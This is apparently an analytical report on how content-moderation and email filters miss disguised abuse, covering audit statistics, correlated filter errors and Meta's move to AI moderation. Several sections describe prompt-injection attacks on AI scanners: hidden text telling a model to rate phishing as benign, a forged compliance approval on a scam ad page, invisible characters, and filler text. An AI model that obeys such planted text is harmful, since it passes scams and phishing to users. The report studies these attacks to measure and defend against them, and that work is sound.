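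Checking the removed comments doesn't help either, because in the model all of them are harmful both before and during the attack. Meta estimates precision from samples of content it has acted against (*Precision*, 2025). Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. These figures are useful to people whose posts Meta removes, but they don't cover the content its filters let through.

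Appeals can reveal harmless comments that were wrongly removed, but they also miss the disguised insults that got through, because the people who posted them have no reason to complain. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, compares what is missing from removal and appeal counts to the "dark figure" of crime, the offences that nobody reports to the police.

Readers can report a disguised insult, but the number of reports is an unreliable guide to the amount of abuse. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content violating its policies. Across several policies, that share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

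Accuracy falls only from 99.9% to 99.8% in the model. Facebook reported 100% accuracy alongside its 52% recall. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show the same effect with a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. They conclude that the Act's requirement to report "accuracy" makes sense only if the term means precision and recall.

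### Auditing a random sample

To find out what a filter misses, someone has to read comments that it passed. Facebook (2019) compared this to air-quality stations, which sample the air to estimate how much pollution it contains. A random sample can include content that neither the software nor any user has detected.

Suppose auditors read 10,000 randomly chosen comments from those the filter passed, leaving the gate aside. Before the attack, 1,000 of the 991,000 passed comments are harmful, so the auditors find about 10. During the attack they find about 21. The counts vary by chance from sample to sample, and for rare events the typical variation is roughly the square root of the expected count:

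standard error of the difference = √(10 + 21) ≈ 5.6

The difference of 11 is therefore roughly two standard errors. If the site raises an alarm only at two standard errors or more, it will miss this attack about half the time, even though the attack has doubled the amount of published abuse. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the auditors would need to read about 21,000 comments before the attack and as many during it.

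Regular audits work better. If the site checks 10,000 comments every day, its auditors soon learn that a count of 10 is normal, and a day with 21 stands out because it is more than three standard errors above that. Small attacks are much harder to detect. If authors alter only 5% of harmful comments and 30% of those flip, the auditors would need samples of about 900,000 comments before and during the attack to detect it.

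An audit can show that more harmful comments are getting through, but the cause may be a rise in abuse. If the number of harmful comments doubled, the auditors would find about 20, close to the 21 they find in the attack. Removals would double to 18,000, whereas in the attack they fall to 7,920, so auditors can use the removal count alongside the audit to tell the two cases apart. They can also read the 21 comments they found, about 13 of which should be disguised.

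Real changes in content are common enough to cause confusion. In its enforcement report, Meta said that violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% of views to 0.20–0.21% within half a year, and attributed the rise to world events.

The auditors make mistakes too, and false positives do the most damage when harmful content is rare. Dobi and colleagues give the relationship:

measured share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

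If auditors wrongly mark one harmless comment in 1,000 as harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 10 false detections. The auditors would report 20 harmful comments before the attack and 31 during it, a difference of 1.5 standard errors. A site that knows its auditors' error rates can correct its estimate of the share of harmful comments, but the extra random variation remains.

A change in how auditors work can also look like a change in the content. In late 2025, the measured share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked.

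Sites can reduce the number of labels they need by sampling more heavily where harmful comments are likely. Wei and colleagues sort passed comments into groups by a classifier's score, sample each group at a different rate, and weight the results to give an unbiased total. In their simulation, the best version of this method needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling. In six Reddit communities, the reduction was between 15% and 42%.

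Pinterest samples items according to their number of views and a risk score from its safety models, then corrects for the unequal chances of selection. In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. It may work less well against label flips, because an alteration that fools the filter probably also lowers the risk score. Flipped comments would then rarely enter the sample, and those that did would be weighted heavily, so the estimate would still be right on average but less precise. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a badly degraded risk score, the margin of error grew by 63%. An operator worried about disguised text therefore has a good reason to keep part of the sample purely random.

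Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review, and people check a random portion of the labels. Meta has also begun using AI to measure how much violating content people see. If an alteration fools both the filter and the auditing model, the audit will find 10 harmful comments instead of 21 and show no change, unless human checks catch the error.

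Outsiders can't run such an audit unless the company gives them a random sample of what it published. Tech Policy Press' *The One Simple Trick to Measuring Abuse* proposes requiring platforms to provide such samples of advertisements, large enough in each country for a monthly analysis.

### Repeated attempts and second filters

So far, each commenter has had one attempt. Suppose an altered comment has a 25% chance of passing, and its author can try eight different versions. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

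1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 90%

Real attempts usually aren't independent, because the same filter judges them all and the versions resemble one another. At one extreme, a quarter of comments might pass in any version and the rest in none. Eight attempts would then succeed 25% of the time on average, the same as one. In an intermediate case, half the comments might have a 50% chance per attempt and the other half no chance, and eight attempts would succeed about 50% of the time. An attacker who learns from each rejection can do better than any of these figures, unless the site suspends the account first.

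In the worked model, suppose that authors whose altered comments are blocked try up to twice more, with an independent 60% chance of getting through each time. Another 605 harmful comments get through, and recall falls from 79.2% to 73.2%. More attempts could reduce recall further, but not below 72%, because four-fifths of the harmful commenters never alter anything. Each blocked attempt also counts as a removal, so daily removals would rise from 7,920 to about 8,320, which would look like an improvement even though the filter was missing more harmful comments.

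A second filter helps the defender because the attacker has to get the same text past both. If the chance of passing each filter is 25% and the filters err independently, the chance of passing both is 6.25%. The chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds then falls from 90% to 40%.

Suppose the site in the model adds a second filter with the same recall and flip rate, and blocks any comment that either filter marks as harmful. An altered comment has a 64% chance of passing one filter, including cases where it would have passed unaltered. If the two filters' mistakes were independent, its chance of passing both would be 41%, and the site would miss about 900 harmful comments a day instead of 2,080, for a recall of 91%. If both filters made exactly the same mistakes, the site would still miss 2,080.

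Two language models are likely to fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that when models' errors are positively correlated, there is a limit to how much independent evidence adding more models can provide. By the usual formula for equally correlated errors, n models with a correlation of r provide as much evidence as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, even 100 models provide less evidence than two independent ones.

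Checking a different kind of evidence, such as links and senders, as Microsoft's mail filtering does, is more useful than reading the same words again.

Each additional filter also adds its own false alarms. If a second filter independently flagged 5% of harmless comments, the number of them sent to reviewers each day would rise from 49,500 to about 96,500. The increase would be smaller if the two filters tended to flag the same harmless comments.

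*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured this overlap for seven defences against jailbreaks. If the defences had erred independently, 81% of a set of harmless prompts would have been refused by at least one. When the researchers combined the results of separate tests, the figure was 60%, because the defences refused many of the same prompts. When they ran all seven as one system, it refused 83%, because the defences also affected one another. An operator who tests filters separately and combines the results could therefore badly underestimate the false alarms.

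### Flipped labels as training data

Lykouris and Weng describe a moderation system that learns from reviewers' decisions, but reviewers see only the posts that the algorithm sends them. In the worked model, 648 flips a day get past both the filter and the gate. Nobody labels these comments, so retraining on reviewers' decisions would not correct the mistakes.

A site could make matters worse by training a new filter on the old one's verdicts, which are free and plentiful. The old filter passed 1,280 of the 2,000 altered harmful comments, including 200 that it would have missed anyway, so 64% of the new filter's examples of such comments would be labelled "acceptable". If reviewers had corrected the 432 that the gate caught, the share would be 42%. The mislabelling would be hard to notice in the training data as a whole, because the flips make up only about 0.1% of the comments labelled acceptable.

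*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes an experiment on this process with malicious software. One classifier labels files that attackers have altered, and its labels help to train an updated classifier. The effect depends on the share of altered files that are mislabelled. Training on correctly labelled examples of an attack is a standard defence, but each mislabelled file trains the new classifier to give the wrong answer. The same disguised comments could therefore strengthen or weaken a filter, depending on who labels them.

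Theory suggests that wrong labels can also create new weaknesses. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) studies classifiers that fit every training example exactly, including the mislabelled ones. Such a classifier gives the wrong answer at each mislabelled example, so an attacker may be able to change its answer on a similar text by editing the text slightly to bring it closer to that example. Real filters may not fit all their training examples exactly, and the theory doesn't predict how much recall a particular site would lose.

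To break the cycle, a site needs correct labels for some of the comments its filter passed. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm reserves some review time for posts whose labels would improve later decisions. Random audits also help, but slowly. A daily audit of 10,000 comments would find about 11 flips, so collecting 1,000 correctly labelled flips would take three months. By then, attackers may have changed their methods.

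## Observations from working email and advertising filters

The calculation assumed that people disguise a fifth of harmful comments. Companies that run filters can partly check such assumptions because they see what attackers send. Their reports show that people do try to mislead filters, how they do it, and sometimes in how many messages. The reports seldom show that a disguise changed a filter's verdict. Showing this would require a second verdict on the same message without the disguise, but most reports only count the messages that a filter detected.

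Most of the evidence also comes from firms that sell protection. These vendors have reason to describe a threat as new and growing, and to say that their own product stopped it. Few would publish how many phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords) their product let through.

### Invisible characters in loan offers

In September 2026, Microsoft described a phishing campaign that offered loans and credit lines to businesses. The senders put an invisible character inside words such as "funding". Recipients saw the ordinary word, but a filter searching for that exact string would not find it. The character belongs to a rarely used part of Unicode that AI security researchers had publicized in 2025 as a place to hide instructions to language models.

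Microsoft's researchers found the campaign while searching email for such hidden instructions. Their first search kept flagging harmless messages that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters. After they excluded these, the search matched about 21,000 messages on Sunday, 8 February 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. The count had also been low on the weekdays before, so the weekend doesn't explain the jump. During the first weeks, the senders sent between 1 million and 2.37 million matching messages every weekday and almost none at weekends. By late March the weekday volume had fallen by about 80%, and little remained after 15 May.

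The messages that Microsoft examined contained no instructions to an AI, so the senders seem to have aimed at filters in general. Splitting a word defeats a simple keyword search and can change how a tokeniser divides the word, as in the *TokenBreak* experiments. Microsoft considers machine-learning classifiers the more valuable target for such an attacker, but this is an interpretation, since the messages don't show which kind of filter the senders had in mind.

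According to Microsoft, layers that did not depend on the characters flagged over 99% of the messages. These layers checked the reputation of senders, links and internet addresses, looked for forged senders and imitated brands, and classified messages by machine learning. Microsoft's system can also read the visible words from a picture of a message. Because the figure combines all of these, it doesn't show how often a classifier that read only the text would have been right. Such a classifier could have regularly misjudged disguised messages that were flagged because of the sender's reputation.

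Microsoft doesn't say what happened to the remaining messages. One per cent of the mail on the busiest day would be 23,700 messages. A total for the campaign requires some guesswork. Suppose the weekday volume averaged 1.5 million for four weeks, 0.9 million for the next three and 0.3 million for the last seven:

20 × 1.5 million + 15 × 0.9 million + 35 × 0.3 million = 54 million messages

1% of 54 million = 540,000 messages

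If the other layers flagged 99.9% instead of 99%, 54,000 messages would remain. Both figures are upper limits on how many reached people, because Microsoft counted these messages by searching for the characters and could have blocked every one for containing them. But the search may only have recorded matches without blocking them at the time. Some of the messages that got through might also have passed without any disguise, and those would not be label flips.

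Most of the mail went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing service, which made the senders look more respectable. The service also replaced their links with its own tracking links, so the usual checks on senders and links had less information to use. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it had tested the technique on its own moderation system, which gave messages the same verdicts with and without invisible characters. Yet its service had carried the campaign for months. Perhaps its moderation also passed the undisguised offers, which may have read like ordinary advertising, or perhaps the company had improved the system before testing it.

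The campaign started before the senders adopted the invisible characters and continued after they dropped them. They may have dropped the characters because the trick did not help, or because they routinely change tricks every few months.

### A scam advertisement with a message for the reviewer

Advertising platforms increasingly use language models to screen advertisements and the pages they lead to. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, announced that it had found a page containing text meant for such a model and hidden from visitors. *Fooling AI Agents*, Unit 42's full account from March 2026, describes the page, which sold "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The hidden text claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement, and repeated that it was approved.

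The page contained 24 such attempts, written in several languages and hidden in several places. The page's author had labelled each one in the code by its method, and so may have been working through a list of known techniques. In experiments, forged notes from editors and security staff misled models more often than plain commands did, and the forged approval resembles those notes. An AI reviewer that read the page's code without further protection might well have accepted the forged approval.

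Unit 42 writes that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed ad checker, although the heading of its account calls this case the first real-world bypass of an AI ad review and many retellings have treated it as a success. The page's existence is little evidence of success, because anyone can put a page on their own domain without an advertising platform's approval. Confirming a success would require the platform's records of whether the page's author submitted the advertisement, whether a language model reviewed it, and what the outcome was. Even if those records showed an approval, the reviewer might have passed the same page without the hidden text.

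Unit 42 acknowledges that it has limited information about which techniques succeed, so it ranks attacks by what the attackers intended. Even a failed attempt to get a scam approved counts as "high severity". This ranking is reasonable for deciding what to investigate, but a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of damage.

### Emails addressed to AI scanners

Phishing emails containing text that seemed meant for AI scanners began to attract attention in August 2025. One warned recipients that their Gmail password was about to expire, and its source contained instructions for a language model to reason at great length and from many perspectives. Such instructions would delay an analysis but not obviously change its verdict. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) reports that the researcher who found the email could not say for certain that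 the sender meant to attack an AI. The text might have been noise or a deliberate false trail.

The phishing email described in Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* reached an inbox. The article attributes this to the sender checks, since the message passed two and failed a third. It describes what the email's hidden text could have done to an AI scanner, but doesn't report that a scanner read it.

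The security company StrongestLayer found a more direct attempt in a fake Booking.com invoice emailed on 6 September 2025. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports that hidden text instructed a language model to classify the email as benign and supplied a ready-made low-risk assessment. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in 2022, and a file it downloaded contained similar text for AI tools. The article doesn't report how any scanner classified the email or how many emails were sent. StrongestLayer's technology chief told SC Media that security models often have special training and clean their input more thoroughly than general chatbots, but are still susceptible to the same attacks.

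In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) of the email-security company Sublime Security describe phishing emails that offered a shared document but linked to a page that stole passwords. Far below the link, after a long blank space, was text that imitated a browser's technical information about the pages a user had open. Part of it was in the first person, as if the scanner's own model had written it, and it ended with a promise to ignore any embedded instructions. Scholten and Filar think the senders wanted the model to mistake this text for its real task and overlook the phishing link. They also mention more ordinary possible uses for parts of the text, such as a marker for tracking the software behind the attack.

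Sublime's system flagged these emails. The signals included a sender who had never written to the company before, a link that went through a Google address to a malicious one, an unrelated conversation pasted into the message, and the planted text. Scholten and Filar don't say how many emails the campaign included or whether other companies' filters let them through.

Emails of this kind appear to be rare. In a May 2026 post, Bertiger and Wescott, also of Sublime, wrote that the commands familiar from news stories make up less than 1% of the prompt injection they see. Almost all the rest is hidden text that does not mention the scanner.

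### Harmless text that the recipient can't see

Bertiger and Wescott give two examples. One email was made to look as if it came from a cloud-storage provider and contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter in zero-size text. The other used health insurance as a pretext and contained a passage of fiction in almost the same colour as the background. Neither passage included a request for a verdict. The senders presumably hoped for the same effect as the dilution attack in *ICL-Evader*.

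Sublime caught both emails from signals such as brand imitation, urgent language and suspicious links. Its AI analyst also recognised the irrelevant story as an attempt to get past a filter. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen distinct cases that week. He said Sublime had not seen the trick work, but he could imagine circumstances in which it would. That admission is unusually frank for a vendor, but his account covers only Sublime's own customers and the attempts the company noticed.

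Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports that the company detected more than a million emails with hidden text between April and mid-July 2026, all from a campaign that offered expiring gift cards and reward points. The hidden text consisted of stories, small talk and notes about projects. Microsoft's loan campaign exceeded Barracuda's count in a single day. Barracuda does not report how many of the emails got through or how much mail it screened in total, so the count cannot be used to calculate a success rate or a share of phishing.

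Barracuda presents the hidden text as a threat to language models, which may read an email's source without knowing what the recipient can see. That is plausible, but the same text would also mislead an older filter that scores an email by its proportion of suspicious words, and spammers were hiding text to fool those filters long before language models. It is unclear from the emails alone which kind of filter their senders were trying to fool.

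KnowBe4's *Creating Noise*, published in March 2026, describes a simpler version in which anyone who scrolls far enough can see the filler. According to SC Media's *Phishing emails target AI defenses with unique obfuscation*, the company examined 40 of these emails and found an average of 157 line breaks between the lure and the filler. KnowBe4 selected the emails because they had this feature, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common it is.

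*"Comment stuffing" in an HTML phishing attachment* (Kopriva, 2026), published by the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer-run monitoring service, describes a working phishing page of about 11 kilobytes followed by padding of more than 430,000 copies of a single letter. The file was still within the size limits of ordinary virus scanners, so Kopriva considered whether the sender wanted to dilute the text for an AI classifier or make it too long to analyse in the time available. He thought the second more likely, but called the whole explanation "informed speculation". A client's mail filter had caught the message despite the padding.

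Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, monitored hidden text in email from March 2024 to July 2025, longer than any of the others. Its *Too salty to handle* reports that hidden text is far more common in spam than in legitimate mail. But legitimate senders also hide content, such as tracking images and alternative layouts for small screens. A filter that blocked every email with hidden content would therefore stop a lot of ordinary marketing and perhaps some invoices.

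Talos searched a month of emails that customers had reclassified, which means that a person had disagreed with the filter's verdict. If customers mostly moved messages from "legitimate" to "spam", much of the spam in this sample had got past the filter, and some of it contained hidden content. That content might have helped the messages through, or it might be common in all spam. Talos doesn't compare the sample with spam that the filter had caught, so we can't tell which.

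In one case, Talos observed an effect on a working system. Hidden French words in an English phishing email confused the language detection in Microsoft's mail service, as shown by the language label it attached to the message. Some filters use the language to decide which checks to run, so a wrong label might help a message get through, but the label does not classify the email as spam or legitimate. Talos also tried GPT-4o mini on the source of a real phishing email. With a little hidden text added, the model described the email's purpose as scheduling a meeting instead of requesting an action. This demonstration used only one message and a small general model. Talos calls the effect of hidden text on email defences "underexplored".

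Later accounts often report these attempts as successes. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* is about emails that Sublime caught. The OECD's database of AI incidents, which has AI-written summaries, lists Barracuda's report as *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting*. Barracuda had detected those million emails, but the entry says they evaded detection and classifies them as harm that has already happened. A regulator who counted incidents in such a database would get a badly inflated figure.

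### Instructions planted on web pages

Two surveys of the public web offer a broader view because they started from pages anyone can inspect rather than from one vendor's alarms. In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Google's researchers searched for familiar phrases, such as requests to ignore instructions, had a Gemini model sort the matches by intent, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because research papers and security articles quote the same phrases.

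The genuine cases included pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete a visitor's files, and these looked mostly like experiments by individual site owners. None of Google's categories covers attempts to get harmful content past a moderator. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying numbers, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

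The security company Forcepoint published the results of a similar search in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two searches and notes that neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same wording on several domains and suspected that organised tools were behind it.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the numbers that Google leaves out. The team searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had written four-fifths of the instructions. Only 220, on 127 pages, came from user interactions such as comments on blogs and forums, which are the closest match to the hostel comment. Like Google's survey, this one would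 miss most social media posts behind a login.

The team then tested planted instructions in 5,200 trials, asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained them. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, which shows a model where a piece of text comes from, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

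These rates are far below the 98.7% that a planted command achieved against Gemma 3 27B in the experiments on toxic comments. The task explains part of the difference. Printing random numbers, one of the most common planted commands on the web, has nothing to do with summarising a page, whereas "non-toxic" is already one of the answers a toxicity classifier can give.

Both surveys found pages by searching for known phrases, most of them commands, so it is unsurprising that 99% of the instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' collection try to override the model's task. The surveys would have missed false claims about a text's contents and hidden newsletters, which contain no such phrases. These are the kinds of planted text that did best against trained models in the laboratory and that Sublime sees most often in email.

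### Why laboratory flip rates are so much higher

The experiments and the field reports can both be accurate, even though they seem to conflict. Laboratory attacks often change more than half of a classifier's verdicts, while vendors describe many examples that their filters caught.

A working mail filter judges much more than the text. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes a phishing campaign from August 2025 whose authors had apparently used AI to disguise its code. The company says it blocked the campaign by signals from the sending infrastructure, behaviour and context of the messages, which AI-written disguises leave largely unchanged. An invented example shows what such layers do to a flip rate. Suppose a company receives a million phishing emails, and checks on senders and links stop 99% of them. A language model reads the other 10,000 and normally catches 90%, so 1,000 arrive. Now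 hidden text flips 80% of the verdicts that the model would have got right:

caught by the model = 10,000 × 90% × 20% = 1,800

emails that arrive = 10,000 − 1,800 = 8,200

A laboratory that tested only the model would report a relative attack success rate of 80%. The company would see its overall catch rate fall only from 99.9% to 99.2%, but its employees would receive eight times as much phishing. A figure like Microsoft's "over 99%" is therefore compatible with a text classifier that fails badly. The other layers still limit the damage, as long as the attacker can't get around them too.

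That condition may not last. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) finds that a mismatch between the sender's domain and the link's domain is one of the best clues to mass-produced phishing, and notes that an attacker can easily remove it. The loan campaign's senders had already moved in this direction by using a respected marketing service. Comment sections usually have fewer layers. A new account that posts an insult without a link gives a reputation check little to work on, so the field results for email probably overstate how well a newspaper's comment filter would perform.

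Many of the attacks in the field are also crude. Khodayari and colleagues could trace 95% of the planted instructions they found to 54 templates, and a block of 430,000 identical letters would be obvious to anyone who opened the file. Researchers, by contrast, choose the best of many attacks and often revise them in response to a model's verdicts. Hiding an attack also gives the filter something to detect. Microsoft found the invisible characters so rare in normal mail that their presence alone became a strong warning, and Barracuda advises comparing what the recipient sees with the underlying source. Experiments that give the classifier plain text and don't check for tampering leave out this risk of detection.

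Small additions may not achieve much. *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks* (2026), a student poster, tested a detector that caught 99.7% of unaltered phishing emails. Adding harmless words at the beginning flipped 3.8% of the verdicts, adding them at the end flipped 0.7%, and having a language model rewrite the email in a polished business style flipped 11.7%. KnowBe4's emails and Kopriva's attachment also had their filler at the end, but far more of it than a few words. The rewriting result is more worrying for anyone who relies on field counts, because a rewritten email contains no hidden text or odd characters, so none of the searches described here would have counted it.

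Laboratory studies also test different targets from working filters. They usually test one model with one prompt, and that choice can matter more than the attack. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* reports that GPT-4o mini missed under 1% of phishing emails when its prompt put security first and 97% when the prompt stressed efficiency. Nobody outside a mail provider knows which end of this range its filter resembles. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) found that systems that judge whether a website is a phishing site remained vulnerable to hidden instructions even with GPT-5. The paper's combined defences, which included a stricter prompt and a check on the model's output, significantly reduced the attacks' success rate.

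Successful flips are as hard to see in email as in a moderation queue. People who have typed their password into a fake page often don't know there is anything to report. *EvoHarmBench* drew on reported posts that had escaped moderation, but no vendor in this group has published a comparable collection for email.

Vendors could measure the effect of hidden text using emails they have already caught. They could run each email through the part of the filter that reads the text, with and without the hidden text, and count how often the verdict changes. ActiveCampaign's statement describes roughly this kind of test but gives no figures.

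## Platform records and staff accounts of AI moderation

Large social platforms have less control than email security companies over what becomes public about their filters, because European law makes them report on their moderation and their employees sometimes talk to journalists. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the most useful case because it is handing much of its moderation to language models and has published some test results.

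### Meta's move to language models

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a test in which language models detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than the company's existing software and human reviewers did. The following March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years, once the systems consistently did better than its current methods. It would also rely less on outside contractors, which include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

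Meta wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, as well as moderation in areas where adversaries constantly change tactics, such as scams and drug sales. Coping with evasion is therefore part of the company's case for the change. Meta gave several early test results in its announcement but mentioned no test in which people deliberately tried to get past the new systems.

Some of the results involve real attackers. The systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing review team had caught. But those scammers had presumably adapted to the old methods and had little time to adapt to the new ones. In *EvoHarmBench*, the attack's success rate rose from 38% to 80% over twelve rounds of revision, so a filter may work best in its first weeks. Meta also reported that user reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%. Users report only the fakes they recognise,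 so more convincing fakes would also lower the number.

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report from June 2026, says that language models had replaced roughly half of human moderation requests at Meta. The company planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) also puts AI's share of reviews at 50%, but its headline presents the 90% as a share of staff. A company could automate 90% of its spam reviews and still need most of its moderators for other content.

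Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in the spring, 10% of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). The cuts included people from the integrity teams, which work against abuse, as the civil-society network APC notes in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. The 8,000 figure is a poor measure of lost moderation because it covers the whole company and probably leaves out contractors' employees.

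### What employees describe

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that moderation had become "a mess", according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and one employee who tried to contact certain teams about a problem found that they no longer existed. The AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Users also found it harder to get a mistake corrected, even if they knew somebody at the company.

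The Financial Times had heard similar complaints in June. According to The Decoder's summary, one insider said that the models removed harmless posts or quietly limited their reach, and that such a rapid change had too little oversight.

Employees can reliably report how many colleagues they have left and what kinds of mistakes reach them. They are less able to judge how often mistakes happen, because they mostly hear about cases that went wrong. Their accounts also cover wrongful removals far more than violations that the filters missed, which would make sense if they mostly hear from users whose posts were removed.

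Moderation software can also wrongly remove an account because of its behaviour rather than its text. In October, Meta's software took the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, offline ahead of a day of protest, and some users suspected political pressure. Hutchinson (2026), in *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*, quotes Meta's explanation that a Claude tool had been reading profiles and posts at about four times the usual volume, which resembled bot traffic. The software had reacted to this activity, so a more accurate text filter would not have prevented the error.

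### What the 13% and the 10% measure

Meta told the Guardian that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations. The Decoder had already reported both figures in its summary of the June article, so either the "latest tests" were about five months old or later tests gave identical results.

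Meta reported both figures relative to human reviewers' performance, which it did not disclose. Suppose human reviewers remove 100 posts, 91 of which break the rules. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the AI reviewing the same posts would remove about 100 correctly and 8 wrongly, raising precision from 91% to about 93%.

The claim of "10% more" is consistent with either a small or a large drop in misses, depending on how many violations the set contained. If there were 175, people missed 84 and the AI missed 75, a small improvement. If there were 110, people missed 19 and the AI missed 10, about half as many. If Meta's "mistakes" include missed violations, the two figures partly describe the same improvement.

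Meta also needed a way to decide which verdicts were mistakes. Comparing a model's verdicts with those of ordinary reviewers could not show that the model is better than they are, so Meta presumably used more careful reviewers, or perhaps another model. In the statement to the Guardian, as Harrison Dupré quotes it, Meta doesn't explain which.

An average can also hide a decline in accuracy in some languages. Suppose people make 100 mistakes, 70 on English posts and 30 on posts in other languages, and the AI makes 45 on the English posts and 42 on the others. The AI then makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 40% more outside English. Meta's figure and its employees' complaints could therefore both be right. Meta said in March that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the earlier ones covered around 80 languages, but it gave no accuracy figures for any language.

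The averages from the later tests are much more modest than the examples in the March announcement, in which AI caught twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If the later tests also covered sexual solicitation, the AI's results in other categories must have been much weaker, and some may have been worse than the human reviewers' results.

Meta mentioned no test of deliberate evasion in its March announcement or its November statement, though it may have run one privately. If Meta tested the systems on a sample of ordinary posts, the sample would have included the disguises people were already using, but not those they develop after the new filter rejects their first attempts.

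### What the platforms' reports count

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to break down the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation by official EU language. These figures could be used to check the employees' complaints about languages other than English. The Act also requires figures on disputes that users take to outside bodies. Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) addresses both requirements.

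Most entries in such reports begin with an action, such as an order from an authority, a removal, a user report or an appeal. In its August 2025 report for Facebook, Meta (2025) counted 1,965 orders from national authorities to act against illegal content, including 407 about fraud and 391 about hateful conduct. A comment that the filter passes and nobody reports generates no entry.

Meta's enforcement reports use several measures. The table shows what would happen to each if a disguised insult got past the filter and nobody reported it.

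| Measure | What it counts | Effect of the unnoticed insult |
|---|---|---|
| Content actioned | Posts that Meta acted against | None |
| Proactive rate | Share of those posts that Meta found before anyone reported them | None |
| Precision | Share of removals that were correct | None |
| Appealed and restored content | Decisions that users challenged or Meta reversed | None |
| Prevalence | Estimated share of views that went to violating content | Counted if it enters the sample and the labeller recognises it |

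The proactive rate is the easiest of these figures to misread, because it covers only content that was removed. Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Advertisements that fooled both the filter and the users are in neither number, so the remaining 8% is not the share of scams that got past the filter.

Meta's error figures mostly describe wrongful removals. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta removed less than 1% of all content, and about one removal in ten was wrong, so it wrongly removed less than one post in 1,000. In the next quarter, a bug more than doubled false positives for what Meta called a very brief period. A bug that doubled missed violations would have shown up only in prevalence estimates, and a brief one might not have shown up there either.

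The new standard format for European reports includes recall, and Facebook's figure of 52% came from a report in that format. But even a sound figure would combine disguised and undisguised content. A recall of 52% could mean that a filter misses almost half of ordinary abuse, or that it catches most ordinary abuse but misses a large number of disguised posts.

### Appeals about content that stayed up

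People who report a post can appeal if the platform leaves it up, and these appeals are among the few records of what moderation misses. They are rare on small services. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* lists 153 such appeals. The company, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, classed 144 as invalid because they did not challenge an earlier decision, rejected eight and approved one.

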